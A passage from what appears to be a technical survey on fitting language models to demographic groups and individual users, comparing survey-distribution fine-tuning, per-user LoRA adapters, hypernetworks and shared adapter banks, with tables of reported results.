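No single change to the training fixed every dataset. For the MIMIC cardiac patients, separate models eliminated all violations. For the eICU cardiac patients, the model with age and sex as inputs harmed older men. Giving it an input for each combination of age and sex helped older men but harmed older women. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore recommend checking the gain for each group every time. They also point out that people don't always want a more accurate model. A loan applicant, for example, may prefer a mistaken approval to a correct refusal.

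## Fitting language models to demographic groups

Opinion surveys have no correct answers, unlike the clinical datasets in the previous section, where each patient either had the condition or did not. People in the same group also answer differently, so a language model that represents a group has to reproduce the distribution of the group's answers. Survey designers would like such models so they can test questions before paying for interviews.

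In one survey question, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. If 30% of people in the American South answer "very likely", a model that represents Southerners should give that answer a probability of 30%, and give each other answer a probability equal to its share of responses.

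Developers fit language models to demographic groups in two main ways. One is to use a single model for everyone and name the group in the prompt, with or without fine-tuning the model on survey data first. The other is to train a separate LoRA adapter on material from each group and switch between adapters. The single model can make predictions for a group missing from its training data, provided the prompt can describe that group. With separate adapters, every new group needs new data and another round of training.

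### One model trained on 22 groups

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues used the first method in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025). Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 Pew questions for training, each with the answers of 22 American groups. A single attribute, such as region, income, party or religion, defines each group. Every training example names a group and a question, and the loss is the KL divergence between the group's distribution of answers and the model's. All 22 groups share one rank-8 adapter.

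To test the result, Suh and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the group's. Suppose 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% of a group's answers fall on four options, ordered from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A model that predicts 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% has a tenth of the answers one step out of place, for a distance of 0.1. A model that predicts 20%, 40%, 20% and 20% has a tenth of them three steps out of place, for a distance of 0.3. Dividing by the three steps on the scale keeps the distance between 0 and 1. The second model would score higher on a test that checked only the most common answer.

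The test questions came from other Pew surveys, mostly on new topics, and from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. These are average distances for two of the four models, so lower is better:

| Prediction | Pew, Llama-2-7B | Pew, Llama-3-70B | General Social Survey, Llama-2-7B | General Social Survey, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
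| Group named in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

According to the abstract, the reduction is up to 46%. In the results table, the reduction on the Pew questions is 32% to 40% across the four models, measured against the best prompt for each model.

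For individual groups, Suh and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that fine-tuning achieved. The last row of the table gives the lowest distance a model could be expected to reach, which is above zero because a survey of a small group is itself uncertain. For Americans aged 18 to 29, Llama-2-7B's distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096 and the limit was 0.023, so fine-tuning closed 0.089 of a gap of 0.162, or 55%. Across the 22 training groups, the share ranged from 38% to 54%, with an average of 47%. Suh and colleagues think the groups' results are this similar because every group had the same number of training examples.

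The 22 training groups did not include 18-to-29-year-olds. Fine-tuning closed about 43% to 45% of the gap for groups missing from training, almost as much as for the others. However, the training data lacked only the label for young Americans, who had already contributed to the answers of women, Democrats and Southerners. The result therefore does not show that the model can represent people whom the surveys never reached.

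A fine-tuned model could also predict every group's answers better while ignoring which group it was asked about. With only a prompt, Llama-2-7B did barely better than assigning equal shares to every answer, so learning how Americans in general tend to answer polls would have brought its predictions closer to each group's answers. Suh and colleagues checked for this by comparing predictions for six levels of education. In the surveys, people's answers differ more when their levels of education are further apart. Unlike the original model's predictions, the fine-tuned model's predictions followed the same pattern, even though its training data included only two education groups.

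So the model uses the group's name, but the check does not show how much of the improvement depends on it. To measure this, Suh and colleagues would have needed to compare their model with a prediction that gives every group the answers of Americans as a whole.

### Accuracy without the differences between groups

Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues found in *Population Fidelity* (2026) that language models can do very badly in that comparison. They used four questions from the World Values Survey, on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust in other people, and divided the respondents into 687 small groups by country, survey period, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Giving every group the same average answers was at least as accurate as the language model in 157 of 164 tests. This is a demanding standard, because the average comes from real answers to the same question,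 which a model predicting answers to a new question would not have.

The Population Fidelity Score combines three measures. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers and each group's survey answers. Adaptability compares the typical distance between two groups in the model with that in the survey, and falls below 1 if the model exaggerates or shrinks the differences. Structure is the rank correlation between the model's distances and the survey's across all pairs of groups, with negative values counted as 0. The score is the cube root of the product of the three measures, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

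In an example with three groups, the average positions on a scale from 0 to 10 are 4, 5 and 6. One model gives all three groups the same spread of answers, and another swaps the answers of the second and third groups. Both have an accuracy of 0.93 and a score of 0. A third model keeps the groups in order but overstates their differences. It also has an accuracy of 0.93, but its score is 0.82.

Da Silva and colleagues then fine-tuned six open models, with between 2 and 31 billion weights, for Germany and for Mexico, using a separate LoRA adapter for each country. The training data was 50 survey questions and many paraphrases, each with a single target answer for the country. This method comes from an earlier project, CultureLLM.

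| Result | German fine-tuning | Mexican fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Score rose, of 1,440 demographic comparisons | 42.5% | 40.8% |
| Score fell | 49.7% | 48.5% |
| No change | 7.8% | 10.7% |
| Score rose within the target country | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Average change in score within the target country | −0.021 | −0.010 |
| Change in match to the country's average answers | −0.084 | +0.038 |
| Median adaptability within the country, before and after | 0.754, 0.496 | 0.616, 0.421 |

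The 1,440 comparisons cover 30 categories of respondents, such as men, students or Russians, for each of 48 combinations of model, question and method of reading the answer. Most have little to do with Germany, because most categories mix respondents from five countries. The 48 comparisons within Germany are a more relevant test of German fine-tuning, which helped in fewer than half of them.

These figures show no reliable benefit, but they do not establish harm. When da Silva and colleagues repeated the runs that sample written answers, the uncertainty in a single comparison was about 0.07 in Germany and 0.11 in Mexico, far larger than the average changes. Individual results also varied widely. For example, German fine-tuning raised Gemma-4-31B's score on happiness within Germany by 0.37.

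Structure was the weakest of the three measures in 159 of the 164 tests, with a median of 0.06. The low scores may be partly due to small samples. The 26,981 respondents average 39 per group, and if 30% of people in each of two groups trust others, samples of 39 from each would differ by about 8 percentage points by chance alone. Even a perfect model could not predict such differences, and da Silva and colleagues do not report the highest structure score that the data allow. That maximum must be well above 0.06 for at least one question, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had an overall score of 0.726 on religious attendance, which is possible only with a structure score of at least 0.38.

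### Whether the two findings conflict

SubPOP's gains were consistent and the results for Germany and Mexico were mixed because the models were trained on different targets. The German adapters learned one answer per question for all Germans, and nothing in their training data distinguished young Germans from old ones, so it is unsurprising that the differences within Germany shrank. Suh and colleagues tried a similar target by training Llama-2-7B on only each group's most common answer. The distance on Pew questions was 0.163, compared with 0.173 without fine-tuning and 0.106 after training on the full spread of answers.

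The measures also respond differently when a model learns the national average. This can reduce SubPOP's distance, because it brings the model closer to most groups at once, but it does little to raise the Population Fidelity Score if the differences between groups are wrong. For example, fine-tuning on Mexican data moved the models closer to the average Mexican answers, while their average score within Mexico fell slightly.

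But the choice of measure cannot explain everything. Da Silva and colleagues also used SubPOP's data and method to fine-tune Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion weights. On the World Values Survey, its score fell in six of eight tests and rose in the other two, both on religious attendance, the question with the most similar examples in SubPOP. Its accuracy, a measure close to the one Suh and colleagues used, also fell, by an average of less than 0.01.

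Da Silva and colleagues present this as a test of how well SubPOP's training transfers. The test is hard because the model had learned about broad American groups, each defined by one attribute, and had to predict the answers of groups defined by seven attributes in five countries. The result is consistent with SubPOP's success on American polls, but it means that a developer cannot assume the same success for unemployed Mexican women or retired German men.

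Training on full distributions of survey answers from the relevant countries may work better. The same small model, trained on country-level answers from 46 countries, matched the survey averages better in seven of eight tests, and its median score rose from 0.259 to 0.330. However, its training data included the happiness and trust questions for four of the five countries tested.

### How answers to different questions go together

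Both projects score each question separately. Suppose half of a population supports one policy and half supports another, and nobody supports both. A model that draws each person's two answers independently would match both totals exactly, but 25% of its simulated people would support both policies. A researcher who wanted to know whether one party could unite the two camps would get the wrong answer.

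The same problem can occur with averages for whole groups. Suppose support for one policy is 40%, 50% and 60% in three groups, and support for another is 60%, 50% and 40%. A model that predicts 45%, 50% and 55% for both policies is wrong by less than 7 points on average, but it predicts that groups with more support for one policy also have more support for the other, when the opposite is true. Predicting 50% everywhere would give the same average error.

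In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared the two main methods, which are training separate adapters for each group and prompting a single model. For the adapters, they used OpinionGPT, a set of LoRA adapters trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of a particular group, such as Germans, answer questions. For the prompting, they told the original model, Phi-3, to answer as a member of the group, which is known as persona prompting. They ran both methods on 193 World Values Survey questions for ten groups, including men, liberals, Germans and Latin Americans, and sampled 500 answers to each question.

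On individual questions, OpinionGPT was closer to the survey than the original model for all ten groups, and closer than persona prompting for eight of them. Williams and colleagues then calculated how the groups' average answers to each pair of questions were correlated. They compared these correlations with the survey's, first for single questions and then for 12 broad topics. In the table, "match" is the correlation between the model's set of correlations and the survey's, and "error" is the typical difference in size between them.

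| Source of the answers | Questions, match | Questions, error | Topics, match | Topics, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT adapters | 0.09 | 0.64 | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| Persona prompting | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Survey answers shuffled between groups | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| One half of the survey against the other | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The results of both persona prompting and separate adapters are far closer to shuffled answers than to the survey. Persona prompting matches the survey's pattern somewhat better, possibly because one set of weights produces the answers for every group. Nothing keeps the separate adapters consistent with each other, and Williams and colleagues suggest that they may have diverged. A penalty on each adapter's distance from a shared model, as in partial pooling, might limit this, but the study did not test one.

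These results are weak evidence against adapters in general. OpinionGPT was trained on Reddit posts rather than surveys, and people who post there may not be typical of their group. The comparison also covers only one small base model. Each correlation is calculated from ten group averages, so it can show, for example, whether the groups that value religion most also respect authority most, but not whether the same individuals do both.

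### Group preferences from a few examples

Developers also use people's judgements to train chatbots. Annotators choose between two answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the usual model puts the probability that someone prefers the first answer at

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

If 70% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, a shared reward model would learn to score the short answer 0.85 higher. A chatbot trained only to maximise that score would give everyone short answers, including the 30% who prefer long ones. Scoring answers separately for each group could avoid this if the groups differ in which length they prefer, but most groups would have few examples to train on.

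*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) reduced the number of examples needed to fit a language model to a group by learning from other groups. The method adds a small network to the language model and trains that network, on a set of groups, to predict some of each group's preferences from the others. The network can then predict a new group's preferences from a few examples without further training.

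The tests of the new method covered 22 American groups and 14 countries, using survey answers as the preferences. Each new group supplied 15 examples with one language model and 20 with another. Fine-tuning a separate LoRA adapter for each group on so few examples helped somewhat, and training a separate reward model for each did worse. The new method beat the best competing method by an average of 7.1% on the American groups and 8.4% on the countries. On the American groups, that competitor was a language model fine-tuned to use examples from many groups, so the two best methods there both learned from groups other than the target.

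Each of the 15 examples, however, is the share of a whole group that chose a particular answer, so it may summarise hundreds of interviews. A developer who asked 15 members of a new group one question each would have much less information. All the questions were also multiple choice, so the results provide little evidence about preferences between long chatbot answers.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains one model for all groups and, like group DRO, gives more weight in training to the groups the model serves worst. The method uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. The prompt includes the group, so the model can learn to answer the same question differently for different groups.

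The algorithm also divides each example's loss by the size of its group, so examples from smaller groups produce larger updates. On survey data from several countries, Ramesh and colleagues report clearly better results for the worst-served groups and smaller differences between groups.

A group's loss can be high because its members disagree, even when the model fits them as well as possible. If they split evenly between two answers, the average loss on that choice cannot fall below 0.69. If 90% of another group agree, the minimum is 0.33. The algorithm would keep giving more weight to the divided group, even when more training could not lower its loss. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst case can reduce average performance, and they also tried a compromise between worst-case and average performance.

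### Differences within a group

Even a perfect model of a group gives little information about any one member if the group is divided. On da Silva and colleagues' trust question, the small groups differed from the overall average by about 13 points, partly by chance. Suppose 40% of one group and 55% of another say that most people can be trusted. Two people chosen at random from different groups would disagree 51% of the time, compared with 48% for two people from the first group. A model that gave every member of the first group its most common answer would be wrong about 40% of them.

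A language model's answers can vary more or less than those of the group it is meant to represent. Williams and colleagues found that the original model's answers varied less than the survey responses, and that persona prompting reduced the variation further, often producing the same stereotyped answer nearly every time. OpinionGPT's answers varied more than the original model's, and frequently more than the real group's. For liberals and conservatives, every version's answers varied less than the real group's.

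Zhao and colleagues also tested their method on individuals. They took 100 people from each of 15 surveys, gave the method 12 of each person's answers and used it to predict 18 others. It did better than a model prompted with the person's income, religion, age and other attributes. A person's answers therefore seem to contain information that a demographic profile lacks, although the method had also learned from other people in the same surveys and the prompted model had not.

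Separating group differences from individual ones requires several choices from each person, and several people's choices on the same prompt. PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbots from people around the world, has a median of 6 conversations per person. The newer Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has 26. If each conversation gave one independent choice between a short and a long answer, the standard error in estimating how often a person prefers short answers would be up to 20 percentage points with 6 conversations and 10 with 26.

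Community Alignment also has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, and about two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. Its candidate answers were deliberately made to differ from each other, because language models tend to give very similar answers when sampled repeatedly, and people can't show that they want different things by choosing between nearly identical ones.

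Ten judgements on a prompt are enough to show that people disagree about it, but rarely whether the disagreement is between demographic groups. For example, ten people drawn equally from five age groups would give only two judgements per group.

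## Personalising to individual users with little data

Training a separate model for each person avoids having to decide which demographic groups matter, and the model can learn how someone differs from the rest of their group. But most users supply too few examples for a separate model to outperform a shared one. Developers of personal language models therefore train most of the model on other users' data, and their methods differ mainly in how much of the model they fit to the individual.

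### From a user's history to a prediction

Much of this research uses LaMP, a benchmark that Salemi, Mysore and colleagues released in 2023. Each of its seven tasks pairs a new item with the same user's past items. In movie tagging, the model reads a film's description and predicts which of 15 tags the user gave it. The past items are films the user has already tagged. In other tasks, the model predicts a user's star ratings, or writes headlines and paper titles as the user would.

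OPPU, short for One PEFT Per User, gives each person a private LoRA adapter (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning). Tan, Zeng and colleagues proposed it in 2024. For someone who has tagged 36 films, it works like this:

1. The developer trains a task adapter on films that many other people have tagged. This teaches the model the tags and the form of the answer.
2. The developer merges the task adapter into the model's weights, so that every user starts from the same task-trained model.
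3. Each of the user's 36 films becomes a training example, with the description as the question and the user's tag as the answer. The developer trains a second adapter on these examples and leaves all other weights unchanged.
4. When a new film arrives, the system loads the user's adapter and the model predicts a tag. The prompt can also include similar films from the user's history.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, write the result for one weight matrix as follows, leaving out two scaling constants:

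W_u = W₀ + BA + B_uA_u

Here W₀ is the pretrained matrix, BA is the task adapter that all users share, and B_uA_u is the private adapter of user u.

The main alternative is retrieval, which trains nothing for the individual. A search program picks the past records most similar to the new item, often by counting shared words, and puts them in the prompt. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, compared retrieval with a task adapter, using a model with 3 billion weights. These are accuracies in per cent for users who were not in the task adapter's training data:

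| Task | Original model | With four retrieved records | With task adapter | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging | 13.6 | 27.8 | 46.8 | 54.7 |
| News categories | 25.6 | 54.2 | 64.6 | 74.1 |
| Star ratings | 43.7 | 64.8 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| Which of two papers the user cited | 50.0 | 54.9 | 53.6 | 71.6 |

The task adapter contains nothing about the user, so its lead over retrieval on three of these tasks comes from training on the task. Adding retrieval to the task-trained model then gained another 7 to 18 points. A fair test of a private adapter should therefore start from a model that already has both the task adapter and retrieval.

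### What the user's own history adds

Geyko and colleagues ran such a test on the roughly 100 users per task with the longest histories, with one retrieved record in the prompt. They trained each private adapter on a user's earlier records and tested it on the most recent ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the first three tasks and ROUGE-1 multiplied by 100 for the writing tasks. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's text shares with the user's.

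| Task | Test items per user | Without private adapter | With private adapter | Gain over all items | Average gain per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging | 33 | 36.1 | 48.8 | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| News categories | 123 | 80.5 | 81.1 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Cited papers | 1.2 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Headlines | 67 | 15.8 | 15.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Tweets | 1.1 | 53.5 | 53.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
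| Paper titles | 1.1 | 49.4 | 48.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

The two gains for movie tagging differ because some people tag far more films than others. Suppose one user has 200 test films and gains 20 percentage points in accuracy, while nine users have 10 films each and gain nothing. The model gets 40 more films right out of 290, a gain of 13.8 points over all films, but the average gain across the ten users is 2 points. The gain over all films is the better guide to how many predictions will improve, though a typical user can expect something closer to the average across users.

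When Geyko and colleagues repeated the movie experiment on an iPhone, the gains were 12.0 and 2.7 points. The eight users with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, and groups of users with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. Those eight users account for about half of the average gain per user.

Some of the benefit could come from extra training on films in general. To check this, the researchers gave each user an adapter trained on another user's history. This adapter improved accuracy by 1.2 points over all films and 1.0 per user, while the user's own adapter improved it by 12.7 and 3.0. The user's own history therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the gain over all films, but only about two-thirds of the gain per user.

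The private adapter improved results only slightly on the other tasks. The small gains on news and headlines are informative because those tasks have plenty of test items, but results on the tasks with about one test item per user are not. For example, the average error in predicting star ratings fell from 0.223 to 0.205 stars, which is a total improvement of about two stars across roughly 110 reviews.

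Private adapters can be trained on a user's phone, so the data can stay there, and training time and battery use are not the main obstacle. Half of the users who tagged movies had 36 records or fewer, and training took a median of three minutes. Training on a history of 405 product reviews took 1.7 hours and used nearly half of a full battery charge.

### Generating an adapter instead of training one

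Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, predicted each user's adapter weights instead of training them. Their method, Profile-to-PEFT (P2P), uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. The language model summarises the user's history, and a search program adds a few past records similar to the current request. A text encoder turns this profile into a list of numbers. For each layer and matrix, the hypernetwork combines the list with a code for that position and outputs the adapter weights to use there.

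The developers train the hypernetwork on records from many users. For each user, it generates an adapter from the earlier records, and the language model uses that adapter to predict the later ones. Training adjusts the hypernetwork's weights to reduce the prediction error. The hypernetwork can then generate an adapter for a new user without further training, and Tan and colleagues report that deployment is 33 times faster than with OPPU.

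In tests on randomly chosen users, P2P averaged 58.0% accuracy across three classification tasks, compared with 56.8% for OPPU. P2P was more accurate on movie tagging (44.2% to 39.1%) but less accurate on news categories (71.6% to 78.1%). Putting the user's whole history in the prompt averaged 57.5%, but took 462 milliseconds per request instead of 40.

In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking, with OPPU beating P2P on five of six LaMP tasks, including movie tagging (61.9% to 52.1%). The two teams used different language models and tested different people. Sui and colleagues followed OPPU's own procedure, which selects the users with the longest histories, whose data helps a private adapter most.

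P2P depends on training on a wide range of people. Tan and colleagues found that increasing the number of training users fivefold barely changed accuracy, but drawing them from 50 clusters of similar profiles instead of 10 raised the F1 score for classifying items from unfamiliar kinds of user from about 0.51 to 0.56. Adding more participants in the same experiments likewise improved Oh and Gobet's models only a little.

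### How much of an adapter is personal

A third approach still fits parameters to each user, but far fewer than a whole adapter needs. PLUME keeps the shared task adapter BA and inserts a small square matrix C_u between B and A for each user, so the update becomes BC_uA. The shared matrices determine which changes to the model are possible, and C_u determines how strongly those changes are applied and how they are combined for that user. PLUME also adds a small private correction.

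Li and colleagues tested two versions of PLUME on five writing tasks. In their set-up, the smaller version needed 3.7 million private weights per user, about 2% of the 168 million that OPPU needed. The smaller version's ROUGE-1 scores were within half a point of OPPU's on all five tasks, slightly lower on the three long-form tasks and slightly higher on headlines and paper titles. The larger version, with 11.4 million private weights, did best on the long-form tasks but scored 2.3 points below OPPU on headlines.

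Sui and colleagues measured more directly how much users' adapters have in common. They took private adapters from one set of users, found the 32 output directions in which these adapters changed the model most, and calculated what share of the energy of other users' updates lay in those directions. The energy of an adapter's update to a weight matrix is the sum of the update's squared entries. For example, if an update changes the output by 4 units in one direction and by 3 in another at right angles to it, its energy is 16 + 9 = 25. If only the first direction is among the 32, they cover 16/25, or 64%, of that energy.

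The 32 directions covered between 54% and 68% of the energy in other users' updates, depending on the task, while 32 random directions in the 4,096-dimensional output would cover only 0.8%. A control experiment weakens the evidence this gives that people's preferences vary in a few common ways. The researchers shuffled the training examples among made-up users, so that none had consistent preferences, and trained an adapter for each. Directions from these adapters still covered 38% to 54% of the energy in real users' updates. Most of the overlap must therefore have another source, perhaps that every adapter learns from the same kind of data. Directions from real users covered 14 to 21 percentage points more. Energy measures only the size of a change, so the part of an update that the directions miss could be either personal or useless.

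In a second experiment, Sui and colleagues tested whether the same changes help with all of a user's requests. They kept each private adapter fixed and calculated how strengthening each of eight shared directions would affect the error on individual requests. The effects were more similar for two requests from the same user than for two from different users, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 against 0.06 on news categories and 0.15 against 0.01 on movie tagging. But differences between requests from the same user still accounted for 61% of the variation on news and 83% on movies. OPPU applies the same adapter to all of a user's requests, so it cannot adjust to these differences.

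### Eight numbers per user

Their method, LINEUP, follows from these findings. All users share a bank of 32 small adapters. LINEUP uses the user's history to select a shortlist from the bank, and the current request to weight the four adapters that the model will use. It then adds a correction to the model's internal features, controlled by eight numbers. These are the only weights LINEUP fits to each user, and fitting them takes ten training steps. In the same tests, OPPU fitted 4.19 million weights per user.

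The tests used Llama-2-7B. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the first two tasks, the average error in stars for ratings, and ROUGE-1 multiplied by 100 for the writing tasks.

| Task | Task adapter only | Retrieval | OPPU | P2P | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging | 47.0 | 55.2 | 61.9 | 52.1 | 64.5 |
| News categories | 78.3 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 80.4 | 82.2 |
| Star ratings (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.215 | 0.152 |
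| Headlines | 18.6 | 19.8 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 22.2 |
| Paper titles | 47.7 | 50.4 | 53.5 | 51.8 | 56.4 |
| Tweets | 52.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 54.8 | 59.4 |

LINEUP had the best average on all twelve measures that Sui and colleagues used, but they were evaluating their own method. P2P beat OPPU on average in its own developers' tests but did worse than OPPU in these, so an independent comparison would be more reliable than either. Some of the margins are small. On news categories, LINEUP beat the next-best method by 0.4 points, while its accuracy varied by about 0.5 points between training runs. The rating, paper-title and tweet tasks each have only 107 to 112 test items. The accuracy figures count every item equally, so on movie tagging they may mostly reflect a few heavy users, as the gain over all films did in the smartphone study.

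The eight numbers contribute little. Removing them and the correction they control reduced LINEUP's accuracy on movie tagging by only 1.1 points, to 63.4%. Replacing the shortlist with a random one reduced it to 49.7%, and ignoring the current request when weighting the adapters reduced it to 58.5%. LINEUP's accuracy therefore depends mainly on choosing well among shared adapters, which together with the other shared parts have about 76 million weights. That choice requires the user's history, or at least a stored summary of it, at the time of each request. Sui and colleagues don't count this in the 16 bytes per user they report.

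Even with that added, LINEUP's weights for 1,024 users would take up 151 megabytes by their calculation, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for OPPU's. But with fewer than 17 users, OPPU would need less space.

### Users with almost no history

To imitate new users, Sui and colleagues kept the same people and test items but let each method use only the earliest records in each history. These are the accuracies on news categories, in per cent, for users with an average of 220 records:

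| Method | 1 record | 8 records | 32 records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task adapter only | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Retrieval | 75.0 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| OPPU | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| LINEUP | 80.6 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 82.2 |

With few records, retrieval was worse than no personalisation. If the history contains only one article, the search program returns it even when it is irrelevant to the new one. PerFit, which fits a small personal correction to the model's internal features, fell from 81.8% with the full history to 67.9% with one record. A developer could avoid such losses by using the task adapter for each user until that user has enough records.

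LINEUP was ahead at every length of history, but its lead with one record may not come from personalisation, because a single article contains little information about its author. LINEUP's shared bank adds capacity trained on many users, which could improve predictions for everyone. A test that gave each user a stranger's record, like the control in the smartphone study, would help to separate the two explanations.

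The results for headline generation strengthen this doubt. With one record per user, OPPU raised ROUGE-1 from 18.6 to 21.5 and LINEUP raised it from 18.6 to 21.9. With an average of 270 records, they reached only 21.6 and 22.2. Nearly all of the gain over the task adapter came with the first headline, and one headline seems too little to reveal someone's style. In the smartphone study, where both versions of the model had a retrieved record in the prompt, private adapters improved headline scores by just 0.1.

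*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested very short histories with conversations instead of LaMP tasks. Its method, LatentPersonal, puts a short list of numbers between the two parts of a shared adapter, much as PLUME does with a matrix. An encoder calculates the list from the user's examples, so adding a new user requires no training. The table shows how well answers matched the user's preferences (higher is better) on HiCUPID, a benchmark for personal assistants, and on PRISM, the collection of chatbot feedback described in the previous section.

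| Method | HiCUPID, 1 example | HiCUPID, 8 examples | PRISM, 1 example | PRISM, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 3.85 | 5.52 | 4.11 | 5.84 |
| Private LoRA adapter | 5.57 | 6.26 | 4.05 | 5.23 |
| P2P | 5.64 | 6.17 | 4.15 | 5.68 |
| LatentPersonal | 5.95 | 6.24 | 4.28 | 5.79 |

Without any examples, the original model scored 3.57 on HiCUPID and 4.18 on PRISM. With one example on PRISM, three of these methods scored slightly lower than the original model, and LatentPersonal scored only 0.1 higher. With eight examples, putting them in the prompt gave the best result. On HiCUPID, a private adapter trained on one example raised the score by 2 points, possibly because the example showed the model what kind of answer scores well on the benchmark for all users.

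Chen and colleagues also gave users each other's lists of numbers. On HiCUPID, both these swapped lists and an average over all users did worse than the users' own lists. This suggests that the method learns something personal, though Chen and colleagues, too, were evaluating their own method.

### What personal tuning costs on other people's data

Fitting a model to one user can make it less accurate for everyone else. The LaMP tests cannot detect this, because they score each adapter only on its own user's records for a single task. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* measured this loss of accuracy in image models. Several clients, which stand for hospitals or users' devices, first trained a shared model by federated learning. Each client then fine-tuned its own copy on its local data, and the study tested every copy on that client's test images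 and on those of all the other clients.

It compared full fine-tuning with LP-FT, which trains the last layer first and then all the layers. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Images | What differs between clients | Full fine-tuning, own data | Full fine-tuning, others' data | LP-FT, own data | LP-FT, others' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | Type of image damage | 54.5 | 44.2 | 63.6 | 55.4 |
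| Digit5 | Source of the digits | 91.2 | 67.9 | 91.2 | 82.8 |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 64.9 | 42.5 | 68.5 | 57.5 |
| CelebA | Misleading correlations | 90.6 | 73.8 | 93.2 | 83.3 |
| CheXpert | Misleading correlations | 76.2 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mix of correct answers | 87.2 | 16.7 | 90.2 | 17.7 |

On Digit5, both methods were equally accurate on the client's own data, but full fine-tuning was 15 points less accurate on other clients' digits. On the damaged photographs, it was also 9 points less accurate on the client's own data, probably because each client had too few images to update a whole network safely. As full fine-tuning continued, accuracy on other clients' data kept falling while accuracy on the client's own data rose or stayed level. Neither lower learning rates nor a penalty for moving away from the common model prevented this.

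LP-FT helps little when clients differ in which categories are common in their data. In the last row, each of 20 clients had images mostly from a few of the ten categories. A model can be very accurate for someone whose photographs are nearly all of cats and trucks, yet seldom recognise anything else, and both methods produced models like that.

The study also created concept shift by swapping some labels differently for each client. With half the labels affected, full fine-tuning scored 91.9% on the client's own digits and 56.2% on other clients' digits, while LP-FT scored 90.9% and 72.3%. Lower accuracy on other people's data can be acceptable when users want different answers to the same request, but it is a problem if the user later needs what the model has lost, for example because a hospital starts to treat a new kind of patient.

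### When the user changes

An individual's future requests can also differ from the history that the model learned from. Suppose someone wanted short replies in 80% of 200 old conversations, but in only 30% of the 20 since they changed jobs. The average across all 220 conversations is 75%, so a model that learns it will overestimate how often the user now wants short replies by 45 percentage points. An estimate from the 20 recent conversations alone would have a standard error of about 10 points. Discarding the old data is clearly better here, but after a smaller change in preference it could increase the error.

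OPPU needs another training run to use new records. P2P can generate a new adapter immediately, and Tan and colleagues cite changing preferences as one reason for developing it. Retrieval can use a new record as soon as the system has stored it. But a search program that ranks records by shared words ignores their age, so it may keep putting the user's old habits in the prompt.

The LaMP results for users with long histories already include some of this change, because the test items are each user's most recent records, but they do not show how much it matters. To find out, a developer could train one adapter on a user's oldest 50 records and another on the latest 50, then test both on the same new requests. The limited-history test by Sui and colleagues is similar, but it always kept the earliest records. LINEUP's accuracy on news rose from 81.3% with 32 records to 82.2% with the full history,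 and this improvement could have come from having more records or from having more recent ones.

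## Whether a gain for every group can be verified

Most of the gains in the previous sections are averages over many people. But a patient who tells a hospital her HIV status so that its model can use it cares whether patients like her get more accurate predictions in return. To promise every patient such a gain, the hospital has to check every group, and the groups soon become too small for the check to work.

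### The smallest gain in any group

Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, introduced the benefit of personalisation to express this promise as one number. Let R(h, g) be the error rate of model h in group g, h₀ the generic model and h_p the personalised one. The benefit is

γ = the minimum over all groups g of [R(h₀, g) − R(h_p, g)].

It covers only the fair-use condition that no group does worse with the personalised model than with the generic one. It does not cover absolute accuracy, so γ can be positive even when both models are inaccurate for some group.

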